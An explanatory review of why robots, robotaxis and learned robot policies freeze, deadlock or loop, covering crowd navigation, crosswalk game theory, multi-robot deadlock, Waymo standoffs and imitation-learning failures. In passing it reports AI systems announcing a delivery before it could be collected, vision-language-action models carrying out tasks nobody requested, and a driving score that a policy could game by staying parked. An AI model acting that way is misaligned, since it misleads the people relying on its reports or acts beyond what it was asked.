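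A robot that relies on people to make room may push through them when they don't. Trautman and Patel warn against one such design, in which the planner predicts how people will react to each path the robot might take, and the prediction is always that they will give way. This amounts to assuming that the robot can control the crowd, and they call the result potentially dangerous. Their joint model also lets the robot give way, but it still relies on people to cooperate, as the illustration above showed.

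The simulations in *HiCrowd* show how much some planners depend on people reacting to the robot. The paper tested five planners on scenes from recordings of real pedestrians. When the simulated people reacted to the robot, none of the planners had a collision. When they followed their recorded paths whatever the robot did, two learned planners collided in 44% and 71% of trials. The HiCrowd planner collided in 12%. The same planner without crowd-following collided in 9%, but ran out of time in another 15%. Real people fall between the two versions, since they usually react to a robot but may not if they are looking at their phones.

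A simulation in which people move out of the robot's way can therefore make an aggressive planner look safe. Trautman and Patel found that one of their methods had no collisions in a standard crowd simulator but passed dangerously close to people in 17% of runs on recorded crowds. Some newer tests remove the advantage of aggressive planning. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), for example, the simulated pedestrians avoid one another but ignore the robot. Such a test can be too harsh, because it also penalises a robot for relying on the ordinary cooperation that gets people through crowds.

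### The game of chicken at a crosswalk

A car can also be held up because pedestrians are confident that it will stop. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. In the illustrative payoffs below, the first number in each cell is for the pedestrian and the second is for the car. Waiting subtracts 1 from a side's payoff, and a collision subtracts 100.

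| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the pedestrian waits, the car does best to keep going, and if the pedestrian crosses, the car does best to yield. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each side expects. (If both keep waiting, they are in the same position as two robots in a deadlock.)

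Let q be the probability that the car yields. The pedestrian loses 100(1 − q) on average by crossing and 1 by waiting, so crossing is better only if q is above 99%. A human driver may be drunk or distracted, and that risk can be enough to keep the pedestrian on the kerb. If the car has a hard constraint against hitting anyone and can always stop in time, q is 1 and the pedestrian should always cross. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes the same reversal in Millard-Ball's model, where the pedestrian yields to an ordinary car but crosses first when the car is self-driving.

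One pedestrian costs the car only a few seconds, but others may follow. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and each steps out immediately. If the car needs a gap of g seconds between arrivals, its average wait for one to begin is

(e^(λg) − 1)/λ − g.

If the car needs a gap between pedestrians of, for example, 8 seconds, its average wait is about 4 seconds when one arrives every ten seconds, 99 seconds when one arrives every two seconds, and 50 minutes when one arrives every second. One person can also hold the car in place indefinitely by standing in front of it. Better forecasting won't get the car moving, because its forecast that people will keep stepping out is already correct.

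The car could get its turn back if pedestrians thought it might not stop, but a designer can hardly build in a real chance of hitting someone. Creeping forward, as Google's car did in Austin, avoids that danger and may still suggest that the car is about to go. This works less well once people learn that the car will always stop.

Pedestrians also need to recognise a self-driving car, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes in its article on Millard-Ball's paper. Suppose human drivers yield 90% of the time and self-driving cars always yield. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart should cross only when more than 90% of cars are self-driving. If the pedestrian can tell them apart, there is no reason to wait for a self-driving car, even if it is the only one in the city.

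Millard-Ball sees a benefit in this, because streets where pedestrians can safely assert themselves may become better places to walk. UC Santa Cruz reports that he also expects the disadvantage to slow self-driving cars in cities and perhaps discourage people from adopting them.

These are predictions from a model, and the field observations are too few to test them. The cyclist in Austin who held up Google's car three times was only trying to keep his balance. The clearest case of someone deliberately blocking a robot comes from the Caltech cafeteria, where the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path whenever a collision seemed imminent. One customer worked this out and kept moving round with the robot to stay in front of it, which the researchers named the "robot dance". To measure how common such behaviour is on streets, researchers would need to compare how often people step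 out in front of recognisable self-driving cars and ordinary cars at the same crossings.

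## Why do robots block one another?

A pedestrian who blocks a robot will eventually walk away, but another robot may stay, especially if it runs the same program and is waiting for the first robot to move.

### Four cars in a junction

In 1971 the computer scientist Edward Coffman and two colleagues set out four conditions that must all hold before programs can deadlock over shared resources such as memory. The same conditions apply to road space.

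Suppose traffic drives on the right, and four cars enter a small crossroads together, one from each direction, all going straight on. Each quarter of the crossroads has room for one car. The northbound car is in the south-east quarter and needs the north-east quarter, which the westbound car occupies. The westbound car needs the north-west quarter, which the southbound car occupies. The southbound car needs the south-west quarter, which the eastbound car occupies, and the eastbound car needs the south-east quarter, which the northbound car occupies.

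| Condition | In the junction | A remedy that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | A quarter has room for only one car | A flyover, which gives crossing traffic separate space |
| Hold and wait | Each car keeps its quarter while it waits for the next | A rule that no car enters until its whole way across is clear |
| No forced release | Nobody can take a quarter from the car in it | A tow truck, or an order to reverse |
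| Circular wait | The chain of waiting cars closes on itself | A limit of three cars in the junction |

Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. The limit of three cars works because it leaves one quarter empty, so the car that needs it can move in and drive out if the road beyond is clear. The rule about a clear way across costs nothing to build, but it makes some cars wait when they could safely have started.

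Coffman's conditions apply to agents that hold something the others need. Two cars that stop at their stop lines and give way to each other hold no part of the junction, so a rule against entering a blocked junction doesn't help them, and they need a rule about who goes first instead.

### Two robots on one line

Two robots with identical safety filters can block each other even in an open hall. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that if they face each other and each has its goal directly behind the other, they always stop short of their goals.

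Let D be the distance between the robots and D_s the minimum that their filters allow. The filters use h = D² − D_s² and require dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. Each robot is responsible for half of this condition. At first both drive normally. Then one filter begins to limit its robot, and later the other does too. From that point the robots approach each other as fast as the condition allows, so

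dh/dt = −γh,

and h shrinks exponentially towards zero. If, for illustration, γ is 1 per second, the minimum distance is 1 metre and the robots are 2 metres apart when the second filter takes effect, they are within about a centimetre of the minimum five seconds later.

Neither robot's command has a sideways component, just as with a single robot heading straight for a pillar. A stronger pull towards one robot's goal makes that robot's filter take effect sooner, but the pull doesn't appear in the equation above, so increasing it changes only where the robots stop. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) had found the same kind of deadlock in robots with limited acceleration.

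A more promising approach is to make some robots yield more than others. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) builds these differences into the safety condition and derives requirements that rule out deadlock, without giving any robot absolute priority.

Two robots with equal pulls should rarely line up exactly enough to get stuck, because the stopping point is a saddle, as it was for one robot and a disc with equal weights. When Grover and colleagues tested two wheeled robots, sensor noise made the alignment so hard to arrange that they started the robots in the deadlocked position. Three real robots did deadlock, however, and somebody had to intervene.

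A random nudge would get the robots moving again, but their filters could stop them again. Grover and colleagues instead have the robots detect that they are stuck and circle their midpoint, moving at equal speeds in opposite directions so that the distance between them stays at the minimum. Once they have swapped places, each has a clear path to its goal and drives normally. The researchers prove that the robots then arrive without another deadlock. Both robots have to circle the same way, clockwise or counterclockwise, so both need to be running the method.

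Larger groups of robots are harder to free because they can get stuck in more ways. Grover and colleagues counted four deadlocked arrangements for three robots and 18 for four, distinguished by which pairs of robots are at the minimum distance. Their lower bound for N robots, ½(N + 1)(N − 1)!, gives 420 for six. The published method covers two robots and one of the arrangements for three.

### The reciprocal dance

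Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, step back together, and repeat. Roboticists call this the reciprocal dance, and robots can do it even when they are free to move sideways.

Many robots avoid one another using velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a robot collide with a moving object if the object kept its current velocity. Suppose two robots are approaching head-on and will collide unless their sideways speeds differ by at least 0.2 metres per second. Each calculates its move as if the other will keep going straight, so each moves aside at 0.2 metres per second. If they move in opposite directions, the difference is 0.4, twice what they need. At the next step, each robot calculates that the other's sideways movement is enough to avoid a collision, so both go straight again and are back on a collision course.

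With reciprocal velocity obstacles, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues introduced in 2008, each robot makes half of the correction and relies on the other for the rest. In the example, each moves aside at 0.1, which is just enough, and neither returns to a straight course too early.

This determines how far each robot moves but not in which direction. If both move east at 0.1, the difference in their sideways speeds is still zero. Assuming the other robot does its half, each can now avoid a collision without departing from a straight course, so both straighten up and the dance continues.

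Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, train robots to choose which side to pass each other on. They describe a pass by its winding number, the total change in the direction from one robot to the other, measured in full turns. A complete head-on pass gives about +½ on one side and −½ on the other. An earlier method rewarded winding numbers far from zero, whether positive or negative, so both sides remained equally good and the robots could keep switching between them. For each neighbour, the new planner sets a target winding number, whose sign determines the side, and a weight for how much that neighbour matters.

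The robots don't communicate their goals or plans, but they all use the same planner, which was trained alongside copies of itself, so in effect they follow a shared convention. The method worked in simulation and on small tabletop robots, but only in open space, and the team had to train a separate planner for each number of robots.

### Doorways and crossings

Two robots can't pass each other in a doorway wide enough for only one, so one has to let the other go first. The controller in *LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) compares the line joining two robots with the direction of their relative motion. If the line and the direction nearly coincide, the robots are on course to meet, and the controller makes a small change in speed before they get stuck, so that one can go first.

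In simulated doorways and intersections, the method had a 100% success rate, with no collisions or deadlocks. The methods it was compared with failed in these settings, including ORCA, a successor to reciprocal velocity obstacles. Chen and Chandra say ORCA can make robots adjust so much in tight spaces that they stall.

Perfect scores in a simulation where every robot uses the same controller are weak evidence of how robots will perform in crowded doorways. *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026) tested a different planner with larger groups at an opening wide enough for one robot. With eight robots, four going each way, the paper reports success in 70% of runs, compared with 23% for a standard planner that samples many possible paths. With twelve robots, the rates fell to 32% and 3%.

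Opposing traffic was no harder than one-way traffic, in which the new planner succeeded in 69% of runs with eight robots and 31% with twelve. Crowding at the opening therefore seems to have mattered more in this test than disagreement about who should go first. The success rates alone don't distinguish deadlocks from collisions.

### How two aircraft settle a tie

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) provides a tie-breaker for airliners that works across airlines and manufacturers. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio units that reply with the aircraft's altitude and a unique 24-bit address. When TCAS predicts a dangerous approach, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend, depending on which should give enough vertical separation. It also sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. Usually one aircraft's system chooses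 first and the other's chooses the opposite direction.

If two aircraft choose at almost the same moment, both may choose to climb. Each then receives a message incompatible with its own choice. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its direction, and the other reverses. For example, if the addresses were 10,000 and 12,000, the aircraft with address 12,000 would descend.

No two aircraft should have the same address, so one address is always lower. Both units compare the same two whole numbers, so measurement noise can't make them disagree. The rule always favours the lower address, but that hardly matters because the ties it breaks are rare and the alternative is a collision.

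Pilots still have to follow TCAS instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the other received one to descend. The first crew instead obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

### Conventions, delays and schedules

If robots that meet head-on all keep right, they won't repeatedly sidestep into each other's path, and they don't need radio to coordinate. At a junction, the usual form of this rule is to give way to the vehicle on the right. This works for two cars, but if four arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule causes the circular wait it was meant to prevent.

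Random delays need even less agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that two robots each wait for a random time of up to four seconds, and block each other again if they start within half a second of each other. The chance of this is 1 − (3.5/4)², or about 23%, and the chance of three failures in a row is about 1.3%. Each robot must detect that the other has started, and their delays must be independent, because two copies of a program that generate the same "random" numbers would keep starting together.

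In a warehouse, a central computer can plan for the whole fleet. It divides the floor into cells and, before any robot moves, gives each one a timetable, so that no two robots occupy the same cell at once or try to swap places in an aisle. This avoids circular waits. But every robot needs a data link, and the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, two robots have 25 combinations of next moves and ten have nearly ten million. Practical schedulers avoid checking every combination, but they may still have to revise the timetable when a robot is delayed.

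Central control can also be temporary. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots with a learned controller stopped in front of a 1.5-metre doorway, each yielding to the others. When the system detected the stall, it coordinated a few robots until they were through the doorway and left the rest alone. In tests of 100 trials per setting, this consistently raised the success rate.

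Cars can also follow a timetable at a single junction by reserving road space. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time and path to a computer at the junction, which grants the request only if no other car has booked the same space at the same time. A car that gets no booking slows down and sends another request. Each car books its whole path across before entering, so no car holds one part of the junction while waiting for another. The computer still needs a rule for ordering competing requests. Chen and Chandra warn that first come, first served can cause congestion when several vehicles arrive together. They say auctions are more flexible but need more communication.

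| Method | What the agents need in common | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand rule | The same rule, but no messages | Four cars can all wait for the car on their right |
| Random delay | No messages or agreed order, only independent delays | Wasted time and occasional repeated ties |
| Central warehouse schedule | One scheduler and a link to every robot | Growing computation and disruption from delays |
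| Road reservation | A message format and a trusted junction computer | Pedestrians and cars without radios can't book |
| TCAS addresses | Unique addresses, a radio link and the same comparison rule | Somebody may not follow the result |

### Waymos among Waymos

Cars with the same owner don't always coordinate. In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco car park complained that driverless Waymo cars were honking at one another in the middle of the night. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle came too close at low speed. According to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*, a car reversing towards another could set off a chain reaction of honking across the car park.

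One resident told Pena (2024), in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, that cars returning to charge got congested and began to honk. Waymo's director of product and operations said the honking feature made sense on public roads but had an unintended effect in car parks. The company changed the software twice. It also said it would love a feature that identifies other Waymos, which suggests that the cars treated one another like any other traffic.

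Three Waymos blocked a San Francisco street on 6 December 2025. Two empty cars had touched while making a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street, according to a Waymo statement in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. The third was coming the other way and apparently stopped when it detected them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Waymo's roadside staff drove the first two cars back to the depot.

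This was probably not a deadlock, although people called it a standoff. You can check by drawing an arrow from each vehicle to whatever it is waiting for, since in a deadlock the arrows form a loop. Here the third car was queuing behind a minor crash. It was waiting for the other two cars, which were waiting for Waymo's staff, so the arrows don't form a loop.

Arrows of this kind also show which car to move first. During the San Francisco blackout two weeks later, some robotaxis blocked others. Even prompt advice to drive on is useless to a car while another stands in front of it. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff might have to free particular cars before others, which may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

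### Rival fleets

By autumn 2026 Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla were all running robotaxis in Austin. In October a video showed one car from each company stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The person who filmed it said the Waymo kept edging forward while Tesla's Cybercab backed up to make room, but that repeated moves back and forth didn't clear the street. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) attributes the standoff to separate driving systems that can't negotiate who goes first. This is plausible, but the article includes no explanation from any of the companies, so the cause is unknown.

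A second case followed within days. On 3 November, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab in Austin, posted a photo of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab. He said the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane while another Waymo came up behind him. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) relies on Dowling's posts and doesn't say how long the cars were stuck or how they got out.

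If Dowling's account is right, one Waymo blocked the Cybercab from the front and another from behind, while the Cybercab blocked the front Waymo. Either Waymo might have opened a way out by reversing, if traffic allowed, so Waymo could perhaps have ended the standoff without messaging Tesla. A shared protocol would have been more useful on the narrow street, where cars from different companies had to agree on which one should back up.

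Ownership also affects what each company wants its cars to do. Suppose one car can reach a passing place by reversing for 15 seconds, while the other would need 90 seconds. If one company owned both cars, it would reverse the first, since that wastes less time overall. With two owners, each would prefer the other's car to reverse. A company that made its cars more assertive might save its passengers time, until its rivals did the same and more of these meetings ended in standoffs.

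Two cars running different software can sometimes break a tie by accident, if one tends to push forward and the other to retreat. But they can also repeat the reciprocal dance on a larger scale. If two companies independently program their cars to reverse after ten seconds without progress, both cars reverse, find the road clear and drive forward again. Either company can reduce this risk on its own by making its car's delay random, because the two delays are then unlikely to match. A random delay doesn't create room to pass, though, or help the cars determine which one has the shorter way back.

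For that, the companies would need a common message format for reporting how far each car can reverse, and a tie-breaker for cars that can reverse the same distance. The TCAS rule would work as the tie-breaker, since unique addresses can be compared regardless of who built the vehicles. A human driver would have no such address, so the robotaxis would still need a way to yield when the other vehicle does not reply.

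## Do learned controllers freeze and loop too?

Engineers wrote the rules for most of the controllers described so far. A learned controller, usually called a policy, learns from examples or rewards which action to take in each situation. It may have no explicit rules about keeping clear of people or giving way, in which case it can't get stuck because two such rules conflict. It can still freeze, waver between actions or repeat itself, usually because of how it was trained.

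### Cars that learn to stay stopped

In imitation learning, a neural network learns to copy recorded demonstrations, for example by predicting what a driver did from what the driver saw. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained such networks on an expert program's driving in a simulator. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn left". Some of the cars stopped and never started moving again.

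The researchers called this the inertia problem. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten frames a second. The car is stationary in 300 frames, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last one. A network that predicts "stay stopped" whenever the speed is zero is right in 299 of the 300 frames without using the traffic light. When that network drives, it brakes to a stop and then keeps braking because its speed is zero.

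Codevilla and colleagues counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the accelerator, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. They trained networks on 2 to 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. More ordinary driving probably adds more of the same stops, which strengthens the misleading pattern.

To fix this, they made the network predict the car's speed as well, which pushes it to use visual cues such as a green light or a clear road. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart. Speed readings are one source of false cues, and a recent survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), warns that giving a policy a long history of observations can be another.

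### Arms that never start

Robot arms can have the same problem before they move at all. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, steered a small arm by hand through 225 demonstrations of one task, putting a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. In a typical demonstration, the arm stayed still for nearly three seconds at the start. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on up to 200 of these recordings and retrained one, Diffusion Policy, with the idle openings cut out.

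| Policy | Arm never started | Ball delivered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0 of 300 runs | 150 |
| π0.5 (its better version) | 0 of 200 | 130 |
| SmolVLA | 94 of 200 | 56 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | 106 of 110 | 3 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle openings removed | 15 of 150 | 49 |

In the runs that never started, the policy's commands stayed close to the starting pose, so the motors weren't at fault. Cowling's simplest explanation is that Diffusion Policy had learned from the opening frames to stay still at the start.

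Idle frames can't be the whole cause, though, because ACT and π0.5 learned from the same full recordings and always moved. Lighting also mattered. Cowling ran the main tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and in brighter light Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2.

The usual check on a trained network could not have revealed the problem. It compares the network's predictions with demonstrations kept out of training, and in every demonstration the operator eventually moves. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, reports that the version of Diffusion Policy that almost never started had the lowest prediction error in the study. (That is partly because its predictions covered a shorter stretch of time.)

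Policies can also stall partway through a task. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) links these stalls to places where human demonstrators slowed down for a precise movement. Its method detects the stall and perturbs the robot to get it moving again.

### Two ways round a pillar

Demonstrations can also conflict with one another. Suppose half the drivers in a set of recordings steer 30° left round a pillar and half steer 30° right (again, illustrative numbers). If a network predicts a single angle a and its training minimises the squared error, the average error is

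½(a − 30)² + ½(a + 30)² = a² + 900.

The average squared error is lowest at a = 0, which is straight into the pillar. This problem is called mode averaging. Switching to absolute error doesn't solve it, because every angle from −30° to 30° then has the same average error.

Many newer policies generate one movement like those in the demonstrations instead of averaging them. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in steps until they describe such a movement. Flow matching, a related method, also turns random numbers into a movement. Either method can produce a left turn or a right turn, but seldom produces anything between the two.

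But a policy that draws a new example ten times a second may draw left, then right, which is called mode switching. While the robot is still midway, each draw is like a coin toss, and the chance that twenty in a row agree is about two in a million. The robot therefore wavers as it approaches the pillar, even if its sensors are perfect.

Action chunking reduces how often the policy picks a side at random. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out many of them before the policy predicts again. After a one-second chunk to the left, the robot is well to the left of the pillar, and nearly all the demonstrations that pass through that spot stay on that side. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, note that training a diffusion policy on sequences also makes its successive predictions more consistent.

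Executing a chunk of actions has much the same effect as hysteresis in a planner. It also has a similar drawback, since the robot reacts late to anything that changes during the chunk.

### Where chunks join

The commitment can fail when the robot switches from one chunk to the next. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) studied this at the robotics company Physical Intelligence in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. Their policy, π0.5, took 76 milliseconds to compute a chunk, but the robot needed a command every 20 milliseconds. The robot could either pause between chunks or carry out one chunk while the policy computed the next.

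Computing the next chunk ahead of time avoids the pause, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. In one example, the old chunk goes above an obstacle and the new one goes below it. Jumping from one to the other causes a violent acceleration, while averaging them softens the jump but brings back mode averaging. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also points out that switching between two chunks can be harmful even when both are valid.

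Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk agree with the old one where they overlap. Suppose a robot has 25 actions left in a 50-action chunk when it starts computing the next chunk, and the computation takes as long as six actions. The robot will carry out the first six of the remaining actions before the new chunk is ready, so the method keeps those unchanged in the new chunk. It pulls the next 19 towards the old plan with steadily decreasing strength, which leaves room to respond to new observations. The last 25 actions of the new chunk are unconstrained.

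The team tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking lost no speed, while the method that paused got slower. With two methods that averaged overlapping chunks, conflicts between the plans made the robot oscillate so badly that its protective stop halted it completely.

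The robot always resumes once the computation finishes, so the pause is a delay rather than freezing. *SR-VLA* (2026) cut the average pause for π0.5 from 128 to 48 milliseconds in one set of simulated tasks. Faster computation wouldn't help an arm whose policy outputs commands to stay in place.

### When standing still earns the best score

Reinforcement learning with a large collision penalty can teach a robot to stand still. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a robot has two actions, gets 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 1,000 for hitting someone. At its current skill, 2% of its trips end in a collision.

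- Go: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 points on average.
- Stand still: 0 points.

Standing still is the better choice whenever the chance of a collision is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. A robot that freezes above that threshold is correctly solving the problem its designer set.

Training can make this worse. A controller that collides on 20% of its trips early in training averages −192 points per trip, so it soon learns to stand still and gets no more practice. With more practice, it might have cut its collision rate to 0.5% and averaged about 5 points per trip, which is better than standing still.

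The obvious correction is to penalize waiting. If the robot loses 60 points for standing still through a whole 60-second trial, and the trip itself is short enough to ignore, it goes whenever the chance of a collision is below about 7%. This gets the robot moving, but it would also set off with a 5% chance of hitting someone. By setting the waiting penalty, the designer in effect chooses an acceptable collision rate. The crowd-navigation policy that relaxed its closeness penalty in dense crowds involved a similar choice.

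Scores used to compare finished systems can have the same flaw. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used driving simulation test. The test splits each trip into one-second segments and counts those without harsh acceleration or turning. A stationary car passes every segment, and coding errors made most moving cars fail.

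Across eight driving models, comfort scores had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary, and the two worst drivers had the two best comfort scores. When the researchers fixed the scoring errors and measured comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06. These tests did not use the old score as a training reward, but a policy trained to maximise it could have scored well by staying parked.

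### Passing the butter

Some robots use a large language model to decide what to do next and leave the detailed movements to other software. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs tested only the decision-making. They connected language models to a small wheeled robot in an office. At each step, the model received images and a map and chose one action, such as driving to a point, taking a photo or sending a message. Each model attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people also did the tasks by remote control, using the same tools.

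| | Find packages | Identify the butter | Notice that the user has moved | Wait for pick-up | Plan a long route | Whole delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
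| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Few of the failures the researchers describe were freezes. With Grok 4 controlling it, the robot announced a delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of the packages, lost track of them and gave up. On the long route, models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls. The robot sometimes drifted round the corner anyway, so the researchers attribute Claude's 60% to luck.

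The best-known loop happened during early development, before the scored runs. The robot's battery was running out and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, tried to dock, got a timeout error and reported the failure. After the second attempt, it recommended that a person check the dock. The next message repeated the order to dock.

The battery reading stayed at 19% while the model's replies grew into pages of mock error reports and jokes. By the 25th round, the model was writing a musical about docking. The loop began with a fault, and no decision by the model could have charged the battery from that dock. It continued because the program kept repeating an order that couldn't succeed and had no step for acting on the request for help.

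Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the outburst with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. All these results date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how today's models would score.

### Orders that can't be carried out

A planner with two incompatible hard constraints may find no permitted action and stop, but vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, tend to keep going. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight of these models 1,413 simulated tasks with a contradiction, a missing object, a false description of the scene or a physically impossible request.

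The bad instructions lowered the models' completion rate on the original task by 17 to 56 percentage points, but a failed run didn't necessarily mean the model had declined the instruction. In failed runs, the arms often still approached the original object and began with movements similar to those they made when the instruction was valid. Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help.

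One reason may be that the models can often predict the task without the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked for a visible object other than the scene's usual target, and every policy they tested still mostly picked up the usual one. The new instruction was detectable inside the networks but rarely determined what the arm did. If each scene in the training data appears with only one task, the scene is enough to predict the action, just as zero speed was enough to predict that a car would stay stopped.

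To prevent freezing, some developers delete all the motionless frames from their demonstrations. This leaves no examples of waiting, which may contribute to models acting without an instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every run, and in 30% to 94% of runs, five of them completed some task that nobody had requested.

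Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six models. A separate check compared the first movements planned for the given instruction with those planned for an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This stopped five of the six models when the instruction contained no task. The researchers also retrained one model with examples of holding still. It no longer completed unrequested tasks when given no real instruction, but it still moved when asked for something impossible.

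### Monitors for dithering and stalling

Because a learned policy may not detect that it is stuck, some researchers add a separate monitor. Agia and colleagues built an early one, Sentinel, from two detectors. The first detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive chunks of predicted actions. If the policy predicts its actions for the next two seconds, then predicts again one second later, the two predictions overlap by one second. A policy that is keeping to one course of action should predict similar actions for that second both times. The detector adds up the disagreements over a run and raises an alarm when the total is higher than in nearly all earlier successful runs.

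A motionless robot's actions are perfectly consistent, so this detector misses stalls. The second detector uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, given video of the robot, the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. Any test for a stall needs a deadline, and the time limit provides one. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is slow when a robot is about to knock something over but acceptable when it is standing still. Together, the detectors caught over 97% of failures.

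Sentinel detects failures as they happen but doesn't predict them, a limit that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges. A newer monitor, *Progress Probes P²* (2026), doesn't need the second model. It uses the policy's internal activity to estimate how far the task has advanced, and it needs only successful demonstrations for training. It detected failures at least as well as two competing monitors. However, such a monitor could repeat the policy's mistakes. For example, if the policy treats a missed grasp as successful, its internal activity may still indicate progress.

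Detecting a failure helps only if the system then responds to it. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the arm retraces its recent movements and then returns control to the unchanged policy. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the supervising model first rewords the instruction, and normally takes control only after two confirmed physical failures at the same step. It never takes control because of repeated rewording alone.

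### Are learned robots getting stuck less often?

The clearest sign of improvement is in simulated driving. In Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' tests, two models from 2023, UniAD and VAD, were stationary 46% and 48% of the time and successfully completed 11% and 18% of their routes. Two from 2026, SparseDriveV2 and TFv6, were stationary 7% and 20% of the time and successfully completed 70% and 86%. Stationary time includes proper stops at red lights, so it isn't a freezing rate. But a rule-based driver with privileged information about the simulated world was stationary 20% of the time and successfully completed 91% of its routes, so much of the older models' stationary time was probably unnecessary.

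Newer models for controlling robot arms do not freeze less often. In Cowling's tests, ACT, a model from 2023, started in every run, while SmolVLA, from 2025, failed to start in 47% of runs. The training method and the recordings seem to matter more than the model's age.

Learned controllers also remain unreliable at recovering from a failed grasp. *FoRe* (2026) describes policies that miss an object and then continue to the destination without it, perhaps because the arm is in a similar position to when it carries the object. In *VLCP* (2026), the robot does try again because a model rewrites its control program during the run. It missed at least one grasp in 55 of 75 runs and recovered in 15 of those 55. In some of the others, it kept approaching the object and narrowly missing it until it ran out of attempts.

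Large general-purpose models can now get a simulated car past a blockage, at least in the example *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes. Opus 5 reversed after failed attempts and then found a way round on the right. GPT-6 Astra first braked and waited, then reinterpreted how the traffic was moving and chose a way round. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, kept changing its action while misreading the scene, and ended with a collision and a timeout. Waiting helped GPT-6 Astra only because it kept reassessing the scene, since a model that just waits stays behind a lasting obstacle until time runs out.

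## What should a robot give up when its rules cannot all be met?

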